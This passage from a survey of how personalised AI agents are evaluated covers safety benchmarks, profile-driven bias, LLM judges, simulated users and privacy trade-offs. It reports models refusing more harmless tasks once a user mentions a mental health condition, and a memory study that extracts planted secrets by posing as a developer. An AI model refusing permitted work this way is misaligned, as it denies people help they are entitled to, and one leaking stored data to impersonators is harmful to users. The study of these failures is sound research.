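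GPT-6.1-Sol almost always responded adequately to urgent hazards but often failed to use the personal fact, a failure that a test of hazards alone would have missed. Its joint success rose from 12.9% to 76.4% when it received the memories, so it was usually able to use them. The supplied-memory test also had one turn instead of two, which may account for part of the difference.

Training a model only for safety left it weak at using personal facts, and training it only for personalisation left it weak at handling hazards. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for both, its joint success more than doubled, but it also wrongly flagged more safe requests and made more unnecessary memory checks.

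A reply that fails this benchmark isn't always harmful, because one that handles the hazard well but omits the personal fact also fails. The omission usually matters, though, since human volunteers judged that the fact changed the appropriate action in 52 of 56 cases. No independent clinicians validated the reference actions.

### Safer advice needs sensitive facts

The three most useful attributes in PENGUIN were mental health, emotional state and history of self-harm, which many people would least like an agent to store. Deleting them would reduce what the agent could leak but make some of its advice more dangerous. RAISE limits the number of facts an agent collects, but it gives every question the same weight, whether it is about self-harm or someone's job.

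The agent could reduce this conflict by giving everyone the same conditional warning, such as not to take a painkiller with blood thinners without asking a pharmacist. This requires no personal data, but people may stop reading if every reply has a long list of warnings. The agent could instead ask about the user's medicines when they are relevant and not keep the answer. That protects privacy better than storing it, but the user has to answer each time and may forget to mention something.

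The agent could also store a restriction without the diagnosis, such as "check before suggesting painkillers". This reveals less, though someone who saw the note might guess the diagnosis anyway. Contextual integrity still governs where any stored information may go.

Knowing more about the user doesn't always make an agent safer. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how harmless memories can lead an agent to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

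### When the profile changes an answer that should stay the same

An agent may also use sensitive facts to treat people differently without good reason. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The right answer is joy, whoever is asking, but in the paper's illustration, adding a user profile changes the model's answer to pride or relief.

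They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles, with differences in wealth, family background and social connections. Human annotators looked for questions where the best answer might reasonably depend on such differences, and the researchers removed nine of the 42. These are some of the scores on the rest, as percentages:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
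|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Seven of the 15 models had a statistically significant gap between the two kinds of user, and six of them did better for advantaged users. The gaps were often small. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap was less than one question out of 33 on average, while adding either kind of profile lowered its score by more than three questions. Irrelevant information about the user was therefore a bigger problem for this model than unequal treatment. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the gap between users was larger than the drop in score from adding an advantaged user's profile.

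Fang and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the model is given a profile. Like PERG's performance variation, it detects changes that can cancel out in the accuracy score. Disadvantaged profiles caused more flips than advantaged ones.

In an early attempt to fix the problem, the researchers trained two small models to prefer answers that ignore irrelevant profile details. Before training, Gemma-2-2B scored 5.5 points higher for advantaged users than for other users, but afterwards it scored 2.3 points lower for advantaged users than for the others. Its emotional understanding improved, but its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

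### Changing one attribute at a time

The advantaged and disadvantaged profiles differ in many ways at once. In one pair, the advantaged user is a white man with inherited wealth and a prestigious university post, and the disadvantaged user is a Black woman who teaches part-time and has debts. If a model treats them differently, race, gender, money or status could be the cause. PRISK's figures on which users miss useful suggestions have the same weakness.

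A better test keeps the request and the rest of the profile fixed and changes one attribute. The evaluator should decide beforehand, preferably with independent judges, whether that attribute ought to matter:

| | The attribute should matter | The attribute shouldn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reply changes | Justified, if the new reply is right | Possible stereotype |
| Reply stays the same | The agent has missed a risk | Equal treatment |

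Advice about painkillers should change when the user takes blood thinners, but the interpretation of Kevin's feelings shouldn't change with the user's religion. A test needs cases of both kinds, because if it counts every change as bias, the agent that ignores blood thinners gets the best score. Oh and colleagues include pairs of cases that share an image but differ in the decisive fact. Their trained model succeeded on both cases in only 12.8% of 290 pairs.

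Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested agents on harmless tasks under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a short biography about work and hobbies, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8%, 38.1% and 46.0% of the tasks respectively. The biography alone accounts for 10.3 points of the 18.2-point increase, so measuring the effect of the disclosure requires the biography-only condition as a control.

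The effect of the disclosure was modest in most models and not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect, so the extra sentence alone probably doesn't explain the result. Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma is the cause, since a model may instead treat the disclosure as a sign that the user is vulnerable. Even if the cause is caution, someone who mentions a mental health condition gets less help with a harmless task.

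### Reporting results by group

An average over all users can hide a serious failure for a few. In an invented example, an agent makes safe decisions for 98% of 900 users with no relevant health condition and 60% of 100 users who have one. Its overall safety rate is 94.2%, which looks good even though the agent makes unsafe decisions for 40 of the 100 people most at risk.

Averaging over models can hide differences too. Fang and colleagues built 81 profiles from every combination of three ages, genders, religions and races, and estimated the effect of each attribute separately. When giving emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 4 points lower for non-binary users than for men, while a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored about 5 points higher. The average of these two differences is close to zero, although each model performs differently for non-binary users than for men.

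Evaluators should therefore report scores and refusal rates for each group and each model, with the number of cases. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% safety rate is wide, from about 50% to 69%, because the group has only 100 users. Combined groups, such as older Muslim women, will usually have even fewer cases, so evaluators have to design the test to include enough of them.

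The gap between groups isn't enough to evaluate an agent, because an agent can treat groups equally by serving them all badly. Llama 3.2 90B had a gap of only 2.7 points between advantaged and disadvantaged users, but adding a profile lowered its score by about 20 points for one group and 23 for the other.

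## Can judges and simulated users score personalisation?

An LLM judge that scores Maya's agent has to solve much the same problem as the agent. Her records contain both her old preference for online meetings and her newer acceptance of hybrid ones. The judge must work out whether a past fact still applies, whether it concerns Maya or someone else, and how much weight it should have in this task. A judge that only checked whether the reply used something from her records would reward an agent that still arranges every meeting online.

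*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether a model could infer someone's preferences from a description of that person. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the harder task of deciding whether a finished reply made proper use of a long history.

### Nine ways to misuse a user's history

PersEvalBench has 403 scenarios. Each contains a dialogue of about 27 turns on average, one right reply and one wrong reply. The two replies are meant to be equally accurate, relevant and complete, so that they differ only in how they use the history. Before a language model wrote the dialogues, the researchers specified whether each key fact should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it, the same three roles as in RPEval. Each wrong reply contains one of nine errors:

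| Family | Error | What the wrong reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Under-personalisation | Complete omission | Recommends a gym's nutrition station for a child without considering her peanut allergy |
| | Partial omission | Suggests Android-compatible gifts but ignores the $80 budget |
| | Explicit violation | Urges a nurse on rotating shifts to join a structured programme now |
| Over-personalisation | Irrelevant use | Brings a rule against tribute bands into the choice of a restaurant |
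| | Scope leakage | Brings a holiday-rental owner's own cancellation policy into her question as a diner |
| | Unsupported inference | Assumes that a parent who skipped a costly trip wants a cheap birthday party |
| Misapplied facts | Stale use | Insists on online courses after the user has accepted hybrid ones |
| | Over-dominance | Treats a mild preference for a female doctor as the main criterion |
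| | Underweighting | Mentions an urgent daycare pickup, then suggests doing several other things first |

The judge reads the history and one reply, and labels the reply right, under-personalised or over-personalised. Liu and colleagues compute two rates:

recognition rate = wrong replies with the correct error label / all wrong replies

false-alarm rate = right replies with an error label / all right replies

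For misapplied facts, either error label counts as correct, because such a reply gives one fact too little weight and another too much. Half of all the replies are right, so the two rates also determine the share of all verdicts that are correct, in the last column (all figures are percentages):

| Judge | Recognition rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5 | 24.6 | 71.0 |
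| GLM-5 | 64.3 | 12.2 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5 | 10.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 2.5 | 64.8 |
| Always answers "over-personalised" | 67.7 | 100 | 33.9 |

The last row is a fixed rule that ignores the reply. It has the highest recognition rate because over-personalisation and misapplied facts make up two thirds of the errors, but it rejects every good reply. Ranking judges by false alarms alone would be just as misleading, since it would favour Qwen3-32B, which misses two thirds of the errors. A rule that always answered "right" would have no false alarms and be correct half the time. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but does not report its individual results, so the table may omit a stronger judge.

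Two graduate students did the same task for 100 of the scenarios. Both recognised 34 of the 36 under-personalisation errors (94.4%), compared with 23 (63.9%) for the best judge with published results. The students recognised only 56.3% of the over-personalisation errors on average, compared with 70.0% for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi also wrongly flagged 26% of the correct replies, compared with 5.5% for the students. People may object less to a needless personal reference, which would fit the usefulness ratings in PRISK. The benchmark's labels are also partly a matter of opinion. When the students assigned the three roles themselves, they agreed exactly in 70% of cases, and after they settled their differences, their answers matched the benchmark in 86%.

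The judges also confused the two kinds of error. Across all five judges, 26.6% of verdicts on under-personalised replies called them over-personalised. This is worse than missing the error, because a developer who trusted the verdict would make the agent use the user's information even less. Liu and colleagues read the judges' explanations for these 173 verdicts. In every case, the judge cited real evidence from the history but misjudged whether or where it applied, or how much it mattered.

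Highlighting the relevant turns in the history raised the four models' recognition rates by only 1.5 to 4 points, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. But judges do need at least the evidence that the agent had. In a test with 50 scenarios, deleting the relevant turns raised the false-alarm rate from 12.4% to 67.6%, while deleting the same number of unrelated turns raised it only to 14.4%. If a judge isn't given the message in which Maya accepts hybrid meetings, for example, it may treat a correct hybrid invitation as a mistake.

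The format of the question mattered more than highlighting. When judges rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, the right reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they saw both replies side by side, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. Real systems rarely differ in just one error, though, so comparing them is probably harder. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better reply is good enough to send.

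### What agreement with people is worth

The main argument for LLM judges is that they can score thousands of replies, and do so again each time a developer changes the agent. Studies with human participants are usually small. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies that found a median of only 20 participants per study.

Agreement with people can also be high. Ning and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the marking criteria across 100 attempts at phone tasks, with a kappa of 0.89 out of 1. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 judgements about which of two replies was more personalised and useful, and the judge agreed with the majority in 90.1% of cases. The phone tasks had specific criteria, which probably made agreement easier. In both studies, the annotators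 were not the users the replies were meant for.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on which annotators are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. The study did not test personalisation, where opinions may vary even more.

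Adding a second LLM judge doesn't solve this problem, because models can share the same bias. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared how three people and five models decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a request. The models agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.60) than the people did (0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. A panel of such judges could agree almost unanimously that an agent should have used a fact that most people would leave out.

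Wang and colleagues asked annotators whether the PRISK judge's score and rationale were sound, whereas *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) hid the judge's label and reasoning from an annotator who labelled 400 claims about users. Independent scoring is the stronger test because people can accept a rationale for a score they wouldn't have given. Suppose a judge gives a reply 3 out of 5 because it mentions the user's job unnecessarily. An annotator who would have given it 5 may still find the reason sensible and approve the score, so the check records agreement where independent scores would have differed by two points. Seeing the rationale may also lead the annotator to overlook the same things the judge did.

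Independent annotators still have to guess what another person would want. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who judged replies from an assigned persona's point of view found the work difficult and sometimes skimmed long replies. On personalised requests, pairs of annotators agreed only 40% of the time on average. They had just 24 overlapping judgements, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

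### Judges compared with the users themselves

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised research assistant with both simulated and real users. The assistant, MyScholarQA, builds a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In the test with simulated users, an LLM judge preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons. In an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

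The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists while they used the system. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automated metrics had missed, such as suggestions that were too narrow and profile statements that applied to only some of the user's papers. Balepur and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same material, along with definitions of the faults and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. None did significantly better than always predicting "satisfied", which would have been right about 67% of the time.

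Different prompts or more training might produce a better judge, but few researchers would detect a bad one, because few test with the people who would use the system. Balepur and colleagues found 31 personalisation papers at a major 2025 conference on language processing. Of these, 17 used LLM judges and only two reported studies with real end users.

Training judges on users' choices seems to help. Hong and colleagues built UXBench Pro from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant whose users had agreed to this use of their data. Their judge, called a user reward model, compares two replies and estimates which one the user would prefer. They trained it on cases where users had asked for a new answer, assuming that the new answer was better.

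The model was tested on 800 pairs of replies from real conversations, where the user's behaviour indicated the preferred reply. It picked that reply in 76.9% of cases without a user profile and 81.9% with one. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7%. The best general-purpose judge, GLM-5.1, scored 65.3% without a profile. Giving judges a profile helped mainly when the better reply was the one that suited the user's preferred style, and made little difference when the judge had to recognise the user's current state or underlying need.

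The comparison with general-purpose judges may favour the trained model. Some of the test pairs also came from requests for a new answer, so any mistake in assuming that the later reply is better affects both training and testing.

### The apparent value of a profile

Hong and colleagues used this model to measure whether user profiles improve replies. Seven assistants answered 1,000 requests, with and without a profile of the user. The requests came from conversations in which users had given negative feedback, so they are harder than average. The profiles omit the user's tastes and cover seven broad features, including age, region, education, the price range of the user's device and how often the user rates replies.

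When the judge had no profile, it preferred the personalised reply in 37.5% of comparisons. When it had the user's true profile, this rose to 45.2% for the same replies. Giving it a scrambled profile removed 57% of the increase, so that part depended on having the right profile. A judge that doesn't know the user can therefore undervalue personalisation. The rest of the increase suggests that any profile text makes the judge somewhat more favourable to personalised replies.

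The results also varied greatly with users' feedback habits:

| Type of user | Personalised reply preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive (gives a lot of feedback) | 62.8% |
| Critical (gives mostly dislikes) | 61.3% |
| Lenient (gives mostly likes) | 43.9% |
| Silent (gives no feedback) | 39.5% |
| Light (gives little feedback) | 38.1% |

Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the test cases, which is why the pooled result is 45.2%. When Hong and colleagues gave each group equal weight, the result rose to 49.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. (A simple average of the five rates is 49.1%, so their weighting must differ slightly.) Profiles therefore show no average benefit, either for the benchmark's mix of users or for a population in which all five types are equally common. The differences between groups are more useful to a developer, who could use the profile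 only where it seems to help.

These are the trained judge's estimates, not ratings by the users. Reply length may also explain part of the result, as in *PRISM-X*. Most assistants wrote shorter replies with a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its replies, the less often the judge preferred them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven assistants). GPT-5.5, the only assistant that didn't systematically shorten its replies, was the only one whose personalised replies won in all five groups.

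### Simulated users

A judge that scores single replies can't measure how a conversation develops, so UXBench Pro uses a simulated user that writes the next message, rates its experience on four scales and decides whether to continue. Hong and colleagues tested versions of it against 150 real conversations, and their results show that realistic wording doesn't guarantee realistic reactions. Giving the simulator examples of real users' messages made its wording more realistic with 11 of 12 underlying models, but its explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, became more realistic with only three of the ten models that had complete results. With one model, Hunyuan-3, all four ratings stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of multi-turn conversations.

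Such differences can change an agent's score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The agent had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

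The simulators made the agent's job easier by stating more details at the start and complaining less when something went wrong. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Giving details early is a particular problem when testing whether a personalised agent asks good questions. If a simulated Maya gives the date, her budget and her diet in her first message, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for them. *PrefDisco* avoids this by having its simulated user reveal preferences only when asked, but real people may also answer vaguely or ignore the question.

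Simulated users are also unreliable raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with three to five options. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Asking a simulator to behave more like the people in the study didn't fix the problem. In a small test with GPT-5-mini, some behaviours became more realistic, but an overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

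*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimate an agent's success with people on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones, so evaluators can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

Simulators may still rank agents correctly when they get the absolute success rates wrong. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), the earlier SimulatorArena project found that simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did for maths tutoring and document creation. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

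For personalised agents, that smaller set also needs varied users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulators can obscure differences between demographic groups. A simulator that matches the average user could miss the differences between users that personalisation is meant to serve. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study played assigned customers, so even those results don't show how people react when an agent gets their own preferences wrong.

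### One judge for usefulness and privacy

A judge's bias does more damage when an evaluator compares two metrics scored by the same judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, several open-weight judges gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such replies 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale, while people's scores differed by only 0.03. The models that mentioned users' attributes most often in their own replies also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, though this pattern is based on only five models.

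Such a bias could produce a trade-off in the scores that users don't experience. In an invented example, one version of Maya's agent asks a restaurant for "a quiet table because of her anxiety medication", and another asks for "a quiet table". Both get the same table, so they are equally useful. A judge that rewards visible personalisation might give the first version 4.5 for usefulness and 2 for privacy, and the second 3.5 for usefulness and 5 for privacy. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that protecting Maya's privacy lowers usefulness by a point.

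The same judge could also hide a trade-off. Suppose one version of the dinner invitation has clearer directions and better allergy information but also mentions her medication. Her colleagues would rate its usefulness 4.5 and that of the more discreet version 3.5. If the judge also lowers the first version's usefulness score because of the leak, it may give both versions 3.5. The discreet version then seems to improve privacy without reducing usefulness, and the developer doesn't learn that the guests lost useful information.

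Scoring usefulness and privacy separately reduces this risk. One judge can rate usefulness with no instructions about privacy, while another checks the message against a fixed list of facts that the recipient is allowed to receive. This doesn't remove the usefulness judge's bias for or against personal references, so the evaluator also needs independent human ratings of a sample. An easier check is to rescore the same replies with a judge that has the opposite bias. If the trade-off disappears or reverses, the first judge's bias probably caused it.

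## Measuring a trade-off between two families of metrics

Maya's agent has records of her diet, working habits and medication. Its developer can change what the agent stores, when it recalls a record, how much weight the record carries in a reply and how fast the agent revises it. Changing any of these settings can raise a score in one family of metrics and lower a score in another.

### Four settings and their effects

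The columns below follow the families named by Xu and colleagues, with generalisation again included under adaptivity. "Tested" means at least one experiment supports the entry. "Expected" means the entry follows from how such agents work but has not yet been tested.

| Change | Effectiveness | Adaptivity | Robustness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store more detail | Rises slightly (tested) | More old records to correct (expected) | Falls if many records are irrelevant or planted (tested) | More to leak, but safer advice (both tested) |
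| Recall more records | Rises (tested) | Finds more evidence of a change, and more outdated records (expected) | Irrelevant records crowd out relevant ones (tested) | More leaks if the records contain private details (tested) |
| Give records more weight | Agent ignores fewer useful records (tested) | Old preferences last longer (expected) | Mistaken records cause more errors (tested) | More intrusions from unrelated parts of the user's life (tested) |
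| Revise records faster | Better after real changes, worse after false ones (expected) | Fewer missed updates, more false ones (expected) | Planted records take effect sooner (expected) | Fewer old facts left to leak (tested for deletion only) |

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the first two settings in a single memory system. The system stored the user's full messages, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session, and recalled one, three or six records per question. The researchers hid random codes among a user's past messages and tried to make the agent reveal them by asking outright, asking what it remembered or posing as a developer.

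With full messages stored and the open model Gemma 3 12B, recalling six records instead of one raised the share of correct answers about the user from 46% to 66% and the share of codes revealed from 47% to about 90%. Averaged over the three recall settings, storing key facts instead of full messages cut codes revealed from 73% to 29% and correct answers from 57% to 52%. With only key facts stored, recalling more records made no difference to leaks, because most of the codes were no longer in storage.

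This probably makes summarising look safer than it is. A random code is useless for answering questions, so a summary can omit it without making the answers worse, but the name of Maya's medication is both sensitive and useful.

The study also tested deletion on 50 cases. When the agent deleted only the original message, an attacker could still recover the code from the summary about 20% of the time. Deleting or rewriting the summary as well reduced this to zero, so thorough revision can improve both forgetting and privacy.

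Storing everything isn't always the most useful choice either. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks and measured what share of the five records they retrieved were relevant. When 75% of new records were distractors, this share fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for an agent that kept everything, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% for one that discarded the least valuable records. Without distractors, the choice of discarding method made no clear difference. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) found that deciding separately for each user what to store worked better than applying one rule to everyone, especially when storage was small. But that result comes from a system that knew in advance how each user would use the agent.

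Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, found that rules limiting recall can reduce inappropriate disclosure but also make agents less helpful. They also found that limits on storage or recall made agents more resistant to planted records.

### Choosing between systems with two scores

Suppose a developer has four versions of Maya's agent, each with an invented score out of 5 for usefulness (U) and for privacy (P). One way to choose is to combine the scores with a weight w:

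S = w × U + (1 − w) × P

| Version | Usefulness | Privacy | S with w = 0.5 | S with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.85 | 3.82 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 3.52 |
| D | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.60 | 3.00 |

B beats C on both metrics, so C is not on the Pareto front and no weights would make it the best choice. A, B and D are on the front. B is the best choice with equal weights, and A is the best choice with a weight of 0.8 on usefulness.

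Moving from B to A gains 0.4 points of usefulness and loses 1.4 points of privacy, or 3.5 points of privacy for each point of usefulness. When the weight on usefulness, w, is 0.8, a point of usefulness is worth four points of privacy (0.8/0.2), so A scores highest. As w increases, the best choice changes from D to B at 0.37 and from B to A at 0.78. A's lead at 0.8 is only 0.04 points, which a different judge or another run could easily reverse.

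The developer could instead set a floor, such as a privacy score of at least 3.5, and choose the most useful version that meets it. This rules out A and selects B. With a floor of 4.0, only D qualifies, and usefulness drops from 3.8 to 2.6.

Using weights or a floor can lead an evaluator to select different systems from the same Pareto front. Suppose a fifth version, E, scores 3.2 for usefulness and 4.1 for privacy. None of the others matches it on both metrics, so it is on the front, but at every weight either B or D has a higher weighted score. With a privacy floor of 4.0, the evaluator would select E. Weighted scores also depend on the scales. If the evaluator stretched the privacy scale, the same weight would favour privacy more, but the same versions would be on the front.

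A floor, or minimum acceptable score, suits harms that greater usefulness shouldn't offset, such as revealing a diagnosis to an employer. It should apply separately to the most serious leaks as well as to the average. The right balance also depends on the agent's job. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a medical triage agent, where a missing allergy record could be fatal to a patient, with a casual recipe recommender.

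When a setting has several values, the evaluator can compare whole curves. Chen and colleagues take the highest recall score that a system achieves without exceeding a given leakage rate, and average this over all leakage limits from 0 to 1. For Gemma with full messages, no recall setting leaks less than 47%, so limits below that contribute nothing. The rest of the calculation is

0.46 × (0.83 − 0.47) + 0.60 × (0.90 − 0.83) + 0.66 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.27

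With key facts, the result is 0.39. The higher figure reflects a real improvement, but the measure weights leakage limits of 10% and 90% equally. A developer who could tolerate at most 10% leakage would reject both versions.

### Nineteen models on one plot

*LUNAR* compares personalisation and privacy across 19 models. Its 150 synthetic users each have a 12-week log of purchases, bookings and journeys, with 143,008 records in total. The researchers used anonymised logs from a large commercial platform to make the behaviour realistic. Each user makes two requests, and 188 of the 300 requests need evidence from at least two areas of life.

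In one case, a user asks for boarding advice at 06:42. The log shows a flight at 08:35, a sunscreen spray bought at the airport 24 minutes before the question, and a night in a children's-themed hotel room. A good reply mentions the limits on aerosols, gives tips for travelling with a child and tells the user to hurry.

GPT-5.1 judged each reply on two scales from 1 to 5. Coverage measures how fully the reply addresses this user's needs, and depth measures how much it reasons from the user's data. A generic answer scores 2. A reply that mentions the data but would give anyone else the same advice scores at most 3 for depth, and only a reply that combines several pieces of evidence to infer an unstated need scores 5.

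The table gives the average of the two scores for some of the models. "Relevant records" means the researchers picked out the useful part of the log for the model.

| Model | No log | Full log | Relevant records | Search for 30 records | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.20 | 3.63 | 4.02 | 3.14 | 2.85 |
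| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.12 | 3.11 | 3.39 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.03 | 2.76 | 3.08 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.14 | 2.42 | 3.12 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

All 19 models did better with well-selected records than with the full log, and Qwen3-32B gained 0.7 points. But actual search did worse than the full log for 16 of them, so it must have missed useful records. Mem0 did even worse than search. On requests that needed evidence from several areas of a user's life, Kimi's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when it received evidence from only one. A privacy rule that stopped an agent from combining these areas could therefore make it much less useful.

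GPT-5.1 scored the privacy of each reply separately, from 1 to 5. With 3.0 as the dividing line on both axes, six models, including Kimi and Qwen3.6-35B, had high personalisation and high privacy. Four, including Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had high personalisation and low privacy. The Pareto front consists of Gemini, Kimi, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, in order of falling personalisation and rising privacy.

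Judging by the front, the relationship in this plot seems looser than the clear trade-off the researchers see. Five Qwen models personalised less than GPT-4o-mini. None of them is on the front, so none had a higher privacy score either. Kimi personalised more than the six models between it and GPT-4.1-mini, and it scored at least as well as all of them on privacy. Gemini is on the front because it scored 0.07 points higher than Kimi on personalisation.

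The privacy score also differs from a leakage rate because the user is the only reader. The judge looks for remarks that would make the user uncomfortable, such as "You frequently travel alone" or a needless list of past trips. Such remarks are closer to the irrelevant detail in PRISK than to telling a landlord about a suspended licence.

Part of the conflict may come from the scoring instructions. The personalisation judge may give credit only for what a reply states explicitly, while the privacy judge penalises unrequested conclusions about the user. The sample reply that gets full marks for personalisation starts by telling the user which shop they bought the spray from and at what time. Across 40 replies, human annotators agreed with the judge's ranking in 76.6% of comparisons for personalisation and 71.1% for privacy.

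### Why differences between models can mislead

The models in *LUNAR* differ in size, training, length of reply and manner, and any of these could affect both scores. In this invented example, each of three models gets a better way of selecting records:

| Model | Usefulness, before → after | Privacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 → 3.4 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Y | 3.5 → 3.8 | 3.4 → 3.7 |
| Z | 4.0 → 4.2 | 2.8 → 3.2 |

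The more useful models have lower privacy scores before and after the change, but the change improves both scores for every model. A developer who saw only the differences between models might reject it for fear of losing privacy. Conversely, if stronger models happen to be better at both usefulness and privacy, a developer comparing them could miss that making any one of them use personal data more readily would cause leaks.

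To measure the trade-off, the evaluator changes one setting and keeps the model, users, requests and judge fixed. *LUNAR* nearly does this by testing each model with the full log and with only the relevant records. But it measures privacy only with the full log, so its results can't show whether better selection of records also improves privacy.

### Training that damages privacy

*Privacy Collapse* changes one model at a time. The researchers created 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that solve the task equally well. In the "helpful" reply, the assistant decides for itself which emails, files and other records to use, while in the control reply it asks before using information from elsewhere. For example, both replies tell the user when their last appointment was, but the helpful one also brings up their back pain and offers articles about it.

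They trained copies of six models on each version, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 cases in which an agent has seen private information and must decide whether to pass it on. The table gives the share of correct decisions, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | After helpful training | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
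| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

The paper calls the loss after control training negligible, at under 1.5%, but three models lost 10 to 16 points in these figures. Both kinds of training therefore did some harm. The effect of the helpful style is the difference between the last two columns, which averages 55 points and ranges from 26 to 85.

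Some of the models went from nearly always protecting information to nearly always revealing it. The test offers one answer that protects private information and one that reveals it, so a model that was merely confused would choose the protective answer about half the time. When the models wrote free-form messages on a sample from CIMemories, privacy fell by only about 15% of its starting value.

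Ordinary training data caused smaller losses. Conversations about emotions lowered two models' PrivacyLens scores by 20% and 24%, and customer service chats lowered them by 17% to 19%. Even computer code that printed its internal variables lowered scores by about 20%, while school maths problems had almost no effect. The emotional and customer service data changed scores on a test of harmful requests by at most 2% and didn't lower scores on common-sense questions, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens scores.

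This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the researchers didn't measure any gain in effectiveness. The two sets of training replies were designed to be equally good at the task. Users of the helpful version would answer fewer questions, but the loss of privacy seems far greater than that benefit requires.

The damage was also partly avoidable. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed a model's internal activity furthest from privacy reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the helpful examples in the office data with control examples reduced the loss from 98% to 65%. Showing a model up to 256 helpful examples in its instructions, without training it on them, had no significant effect.

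### Training that improves privacy

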